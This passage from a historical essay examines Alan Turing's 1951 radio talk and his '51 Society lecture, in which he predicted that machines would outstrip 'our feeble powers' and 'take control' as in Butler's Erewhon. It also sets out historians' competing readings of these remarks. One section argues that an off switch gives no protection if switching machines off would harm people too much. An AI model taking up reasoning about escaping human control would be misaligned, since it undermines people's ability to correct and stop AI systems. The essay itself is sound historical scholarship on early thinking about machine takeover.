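Turing's talk was the third of five in a series called "Automatic Calculating Machines". Copeland, in his introduction to the printed text of *Can Digital Computers Think?*, counts it as the second, but Jones found that Hartree had spoken on 5 May and Newman on 8 May. Williams and Maurice Wilkes followed in June. The series aired on the Third Programme, an evening service for serious music, literature and talks. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the BBC put the audience at about 100,000, of whom a third were working class. Turing could not bring himself to listen to the first broadcast, but his mother remembered that he "did pluck up courage" to listen to the repeat in July.

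Turing spent most of the talk restating the case he had made in *Mind*. Near the end he turned to what he called the irrational arguments. He said many people opposed the idea of a thinking machine simply because they did not like it, and he could see why. A thinking machine might be cleverer than people, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep machines subservient, perhaps by switching them off when it mattered, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

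Turing then compared machines with pigs and rats, which might also supersede us one day. He said we do not worry about these animals because we have lived with them for so long without their growing much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, and it was "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

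Turing hedged these remarks heavily. He did not say that the danger would come. He also separated intelligence from control, since people who could switch off their machines might stay in charge even if the machines were cleverer. His thousand years is also an outer limit. In the same talk he thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that people would find it extremely hard to tell it from a man. He did not say how much longer a dangerous machine would take.

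### The talk for the '51 Society

Nobody has established exactly when Turing gave the second talk. The King's College, Cambridge, catalogue lists it (*AMT/B/4*) as a lecture to the Society at Manchester and dates it "c. 1951". That date may be based only on the Society's name.

The history of the Society helps date Turing's talk there. According to *The Fifty-One Society* (Coles and Smith, 2006), the BBC created the Society because Graham Miller, a talks producer in Manchester, wanted a radio version of the old literary and debating societies. Its members came largely from the universities of Manchester, Leeds and Liverpool. Each week a guest opened a debate, which the BBC recorded and edited. The first programme was broadcast on 1 November 1951, so Turing wrote his talk after the radio talk of May, unless he wrote it well before he had anywhere to give it. The programme ran for several years,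 so he may have given the talk as late as 1952 or 1953.

Historians also disagree about whether the BBC broadcast it. Copeland says in his introduction to the talk that Turing gave it on the programme, and Gonçalves calls it a broadcast. Hodges, in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, calls it a lecture and counts only the talk of May 1951 and the discussion of January 1952 as broadcasts. Jones likewise writes that none of the five speakers in the May series took part in any further BBC programme on computers apart from that discussion, though he may have missed a regional debate. Turing may also have read his paper to the Society's members and the BBC never used the recording. Coles and Smith found a rich collection of the Society's files at the BBC's archive in Caversham, and a dated agenda there could settle both questions.

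If there was no broadcast, Turing predicted that machines would take over to a room of about fifty people, and the public heard only the milder version. According to Copeland, the regulars on the panel included Newman, Polanyi and Peter Hilton, a younger mathematician who had worked with Turing and Newman at Bletchley Park. Newman and Polanyi may well have been there to hear Turing, two years after they had argued with him in Emmet's department.

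Turing opened by saying he would question the commonplace "You cannot make a machine to think for you". He then described how a machine might learn. It would keep what he called indexes of experiences, which would list the situations it had been in, what it had done in each, and whether the result was good or bad. Faced with a choice, it would look up similar situations and see what had worked. A teacher would guide it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain.

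Turing next asked his audience to assume, for the sake of argument, that such machines were possible, and to consider the consequences. He expected great opposition to building them, unless religious toleration had advanced a good deal since Galileo's day. Intellectuals would also object, for fear of losing their jobs. He thought they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Sooner or later, he said, people would have to "expect the machines to take control", in the way described in *Erewhon*.

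A scholar's learning is largely lost at death, while a machine could go on adding to its index for centuries and share it with others. That is a reason to expect machines to become cleverer than people, but not to expect them to be in charge, as Turing had recognised in May when he mentioned switching machines off. To explain why machines would take control, he simply referred his audience to Butler.

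### Parallels with 1949

In the table, a remark's link to 1949 is strong if Turing was repeating something from that year's exchanges that his earlier work does not explain, and weak if his earlier work explains the remark just as well.

| Remark of 1951 | Parallel in 1949 | Earlier source | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "heretical" theory; Galileo | Trethowan's call to scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme | The religious objection in the report of 1948 | Moderate |
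| Intellectuals afraid for their jobs | None known | The "masters" of the 1947 lecture | Weak |
| Machines talking to sharpen their wits | A machine's sonnet that another machine would appreciate | The need for company, in the report of 1948 | Moderate |
| Machines taking control, as in *Erewhon* | Trethowan's mention of the Erewhonians | Turing's reading; his friend Furbank | Moderate |
| "You cannot make a machine to think for you" | Hartree's book | Hartree's protest of 1946 and Turing's answer of 1947 | Weak |
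| The pig and the rat | None known | The rival species in the report of 1948 | Weak |
| No comfort from sex appeal or good English | Jefferson on sonnets and on being "charmed by sex" | None close | Strong |

The passage after the pig and the rat in the radio talk is strongly linked to the 1949 exchanges. Turing said that speakers on this subject usually offer "a grain of comfort" by naming a human trait that no machine could ever imitate. They might say that no machine could write good English, be influenced by sex appeal or smoke a pipe. He said he could offer no such comfort, "for I believe that no such bounds can be set".

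Jefferson had used the sonnet as an example and had denied that any mechanism could be charmed by sex, in a passage that Turing quoted in *Mind*. Turing had told *The Times* that he did not think one could "draw the line about sonnets", and his sentence about bounds makes the same claim more generally. Turing may also have had others in mind. *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones 2016) describes two talks on the Third Programme in June 1950 by the physicist Donald MacKay, who said that a computer lacked imagination and that its opinions were not its own. But Jones does not report MacKay saying anything about sex appeal, which suggests that Turing had Jefferson in mind there.

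In 1949 Jefferson listed things machines could not do in order to argue about what minds are, not to comfort people about who would rule. Turing saw that such a list could also comfort them, because if people can always do something that machines cannot, they have some reason to expect to remain in control. Anyone who sets no limit to what machines can do, as Turing had in June 1949, gives up that reason and must ask why machines should stop at equal terms with people.

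The *British Medical Journal*'s 1949 editorial curiously parallels the same passage of Turing's radio talk. Its writer scoffed at machines that would "fall in love, write sonnets, or rule their makers". In the space of a few sentences, Turing mentions sex appeal, good English and machines that people may fail to keep subservient. He could have taken the first two from Jefferson, so the match does not prove that he had read the editorial, but apart from its writer, nobody in 1949 is known to have combined all three.

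The word "heretical" in Turing's title is harder to trace. A heretic denies what everyone around him accepts, and that meaning is enough to explain the title, since Turing opens with a commonplace "usually accepted without question" and then disputes it. He had also mentioned the charge of irreverence in 1948 and Galileo in 1950. But Trethowan, a monk, had asked responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's research, which is close to how a heretic is treated. By 1951 Turing had met with the kind of religious opposition he had described in general terms in 1948.

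Turing had predicted to an audience of mathematicians in 1947 that intellectuals would defend their jobs, so his suspicion in 1951 need not have come from the quarrel. None of his 1949 critics is known to have mentioned employment. In 1947 he expected machines to take over the masters' work, but by 1951 he thought the masters would have a new job as interpreters, struggling to keep up with their machines. This recalls the remark about having "lost track" that had disturbed Lyn Irvine. Turing made that remark to a friend, so it is better evidence of his own thinking than of the quarrel.

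In 1949 Turing imagined one machine reading another's sonnet, and in 1951 he imagined machines sharpening each other's wits. In both cases the machines are company for each other and people are left out. This picture appears in none of his texts from before June 1949, and he seems to have come to it in answering Jefferson. But the sonnet joke was about taste, while in 1951 conversation is a way for machines to become more intelligent. That idea has a source in Turing's own earlier work. As Gonçalves notes, he wrote in 1948 that "the isolated man does not develop any intellectual power". The idea that machines could develop by talking is a small extension of that claim.

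In 1948 Turing had raised the possibility that another animal species might supersede humans, and in 1951 he gave the pig and the rat as examples. He also added a comparison of timescales, millions of years for animals against a thousand for machines. The exchanges of 1949 contain no similar comparison.

### Butler's *Erewhon*

In June 1949, Trethowan wrote a letter about thinking machines that named Turing and used Butler against him. Turing used Butler himself about two years later, when discussing the same subject. No surviving text by Turing from before the letter mentions Butler. He first cited "The Book of the Machines" in the bibliography of his paper in *Mind*, sixteen months after the letter. These dates alone would suggest that Trethowan gave him the idea.

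The evidence that Turing already knew *Erewhon* comes mainly from his mother's memory of his teenage reading. Gonçalves reports that, in a work published in 1959, she named the novel alongside *The Pickwick Papers* and guessed that *Erewhon* "possibly set him to think" about building an intelligent machine. Both books appear in Turing's 1950 paper, *Pickwick* in the dialogue about the sonnet and *Erewhon* in the bibliography. Perhaps he drew on his favourite books from youth, or perhaps she remembered those two because she had seen them in the paper. The first is more probable, since a mother is likely to know what her son read at home, but her memory is not quite independent evidence.

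Gonçalves adds a second route by which Turing could have learned of Butler's ideas. Nicholas Furbank, who became one of Turing's closest friends and his chosen executor, published a book on Butler in 1948. He and Turing met at the end of that summer, nine months before Trethowan wrote to *The Times*. There is no record that they discussed machines, but it would be odd if they never did.

Turing also used the novel differently from Trethowan, who had in mind how the Erewhonians guard themselves against "possible hostility". Turing was thinking of what the machines might do, and he mentioned no hostility. That put him closer to Butler. In the novel, "The Book of the Machines" argues that people already spend their lives feeding and tending machines and could not survive without them, and that this dependence will grow until the machines are the masters. It does not predict an attack. People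 would hardly notice the change, and might even be well looked after.

This supplies the step missing from Turing's argument, which is that an off switch gives people no protection if turning the machine off would do them too much harm. Turing did not state this, and he may have meant only that Butler had imagined machines in charge. But if he meant "in the way that is mentioned" literally, he was relying on something in the novel that he would not have learned from Trethowan's remark about hostility.

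The radio talk does not name Butler, but it also has a trace of him. Butler's fictional author compares how far machines have come in a few hundred years with how slowly animals and plants advance. Turing made the same comparison in the talk, using pigs and rats. He had not mentioned speed in 1948, when he first wrote about a species that might supersede us. Rereading Butler for the paper in *Mind* would explain why he had added the point by 1951.

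Trethowan could have prompted that fresh look, but nobody has shown that he did. A cutting of the letter among Turing's papers, or a mention of it to Newman or Furbank, would be good evidence. So would a draft of the '51 Society talk that answered Trethowan's other points, such as his appeal to people who believe that human beings are "free" or his worry about the country's rulers. But a note by Turing from before June 1949 that connected Butler with computers would show that he did not need the letter to make the connection. Trethowan may have reminded Turing of a book he knew and made it more tempting to cite. Turing enjoyed using an opponent's example against him, as he did with Jefferson's sonnet, so he would have liked to tell an audience that the monk's warning was quite correct.

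### Satire, mockery or forecast

Martin Armstrong published the first reaction to the radio talk, in a review for the BBC's weekly *The Listener*. Jones quotes him as disliking the idea of a thinking machine "not, however, because it frightens me" but because it seemed to him a misuse of words. Jefferson had made the same complaint about saying that wireless valves think. Armstrong treated Turing's question of where we should be if machines thought better than we do as one that other, more nervous people ask. Historians have since disagreed about how seriously Turing meant the question.

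Copeland gave the remarks little attention in 2004. He called the vision of machines taking control "now hackneyed" and wrote, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff." That fairly describes how the ending reads after fifty years of films about robots, but it is a less accurate account of what Turing was doing, because the ideas in the ending come from his most serious work. Turing had argued since 1947 that a machine could learn beyond what its makers foresaw, and in 1948 he had called it indisputable that another species might in theory supersede us.

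Diane Proudfoot, Copeland's frequent co-author, wrote in 2015 that Turing, following Butler, "poked fun at the fear of out-of-control AI". She called his attitude "gentle mockery" with a serious edge, and thought that he almost welcomed the humiliation. The pigs and rats are mocking, as is the idea of professors labouring to follow a machine's conversation. If Proudfoot is right, the link with 1949 is stronger, because Trethowan is the only person in the quarrel known to have expressed such a fear in public, and Turing would be teasing him or people like him. But someone who wants to make a fear look silly does not usually give reasons for it. Turing said that the machines would not die and would learn from each other, declined to offer any comfort, and included himself by saying "we" throughout.

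Gonçalves, who quotes both Copeland and Proudfoot, reads the remarks as satire aimed at intellectuals in powerful positions who would sacrifice independent thought to keep their power. In his view, Turing wanted to humble these intellectuals rather than the whole human race, and hoped that machines would turn them into ordinary people and help spread power through society. The setting of the second talk supports this reading, since the '51 Society was a club of intellectuals and Turing told its members that people like them would be afraid for their jobs.

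The rest of the passage supports this reading less well. Turing said that the intellectuals would probably keep their jobs. He also said that machines would outstrip "our feeble powers" and that humans would feel humbled as a species. If machines took control, power would not spread among people. Gonçalves stresses that Turing imagined individuals bringing up their own machines, and cites Newman's memory of him picturing proud owners who repeat the funny things "my machine" said this morning, but those owners are still in charge.

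Turing expressed his suspicion of intellectuals every year from 1947 to 1951, but the idea of a machine takeover is absent from the 1947 lecture and appears in the 1948 report only as a comparison with animals. Gonçalves also writes that Turing made the same argument in all five years, which overlooks this change and the need to explain it.

Hodges saw both a Shelley and a Frankenstein in Turing, and an "English sense of humour" that muted the Shelley. The comparison with Frankenstein fits the 1949 interview better than the 1951 talks. In the interview, Turing discussed machines without mentioning what they might do to people. In 1951 he raised the danger himself, unprompted, on national radio. As Drew McDermott, an American researcher in artificial intelligence, aptly said in a 2007 remark quoted by Gonçalves, "Turing was his own Mary Shelley." Gonçalves objects that Turing showed none of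 the despair in her novel, and he is right about the tone. But Turing could have been cheerful about the prospect and still thought it real.

### Hartree, the BBC and the new computer

In much of the radio talk, Turing was replying to Hartree, who had spoken ten days earlier. Hartree had warned listeners not to "jump to the conclusion" that a machine was thinking for itself, and had ended with Lovelace's remark in the form "the machine can only do what we know how to order it to perform". Turing pointed out that she had not said "only". He agreed that a machine does what we order, but said we need not know what our orders will lead to. He compared this to planting a seed, which grows even if the planter doesn't understand germination.

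Newman, speaking between them, had already said that a fairly short programme could produce operations so complex that its author could not predict them. He thought Lovelace's remark should be taken "with some reserve", but stopped there because he felt the end of a talk was no place for controversy. He had tried to calm the newspapers in June 1949 and was still cautious, but he now publicly sided with Turing on this question.

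In his '51 Society talk, Turing attacked a common belief that belongs to the same dispute. The dispute was older than the Manchester quarrel and would have been broadcast in May 1951 even if the quarrel had not happened.

The BBC partly prompted the remarks. The producer of the series, Theophilus Stephen Gregory, had been a Methodist minister before he became a Catholic, and his main interests were philosophy and theology. In the programme listing for *Talk by A. M. Turing*, the BBC said the series was about "thinking mechanisms", a description Hartree and Williams would not have used. Hartree told listeners that Turing would deal with thinking, which left Turing the controversial part of the subject. There is no sign that Gregory asked for anything about machines surpassing people. Wilkes told Jones that Gregory had not briefed him and had only corrected his pronunciation.

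Ferranti's new computer, which reached the university in February 1951, is a less likely cause. It made machines more newsworthy, as did another Ferranti machine that played the game of Nim against visitors to the Festival of Britain that summer. But Turing does not seem to have been impressed by the new computer. He said in his talk that imitating a brain would probably take a computer at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, and that nobody would know how to program it. He compared the task to writing a book about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island without enough paper. He also allowed a thousand years for the danger to arrive.

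Turing's own earlier work explains more of the 1951 talks than the BBC or Ferranti does. By October 1950 he had already written about machines that learn in ways nobody foresees, a species that might supersede us, and people's fear of losing their command. In 1951 he added four things: a time limit for the danger, machines that do not die, machines that teach each other by talking, and the plain statement that they would take control. Neither the time limit nor the freedom from death has a counterpart in what survives of the 1949 quarrel. The idea of machines talking to each other comes partly from his joke about the sonnet. Trethowan and the *British Medical Journal* both wrote about dangerous machines in 1949, but Butler had already done so in 1872.
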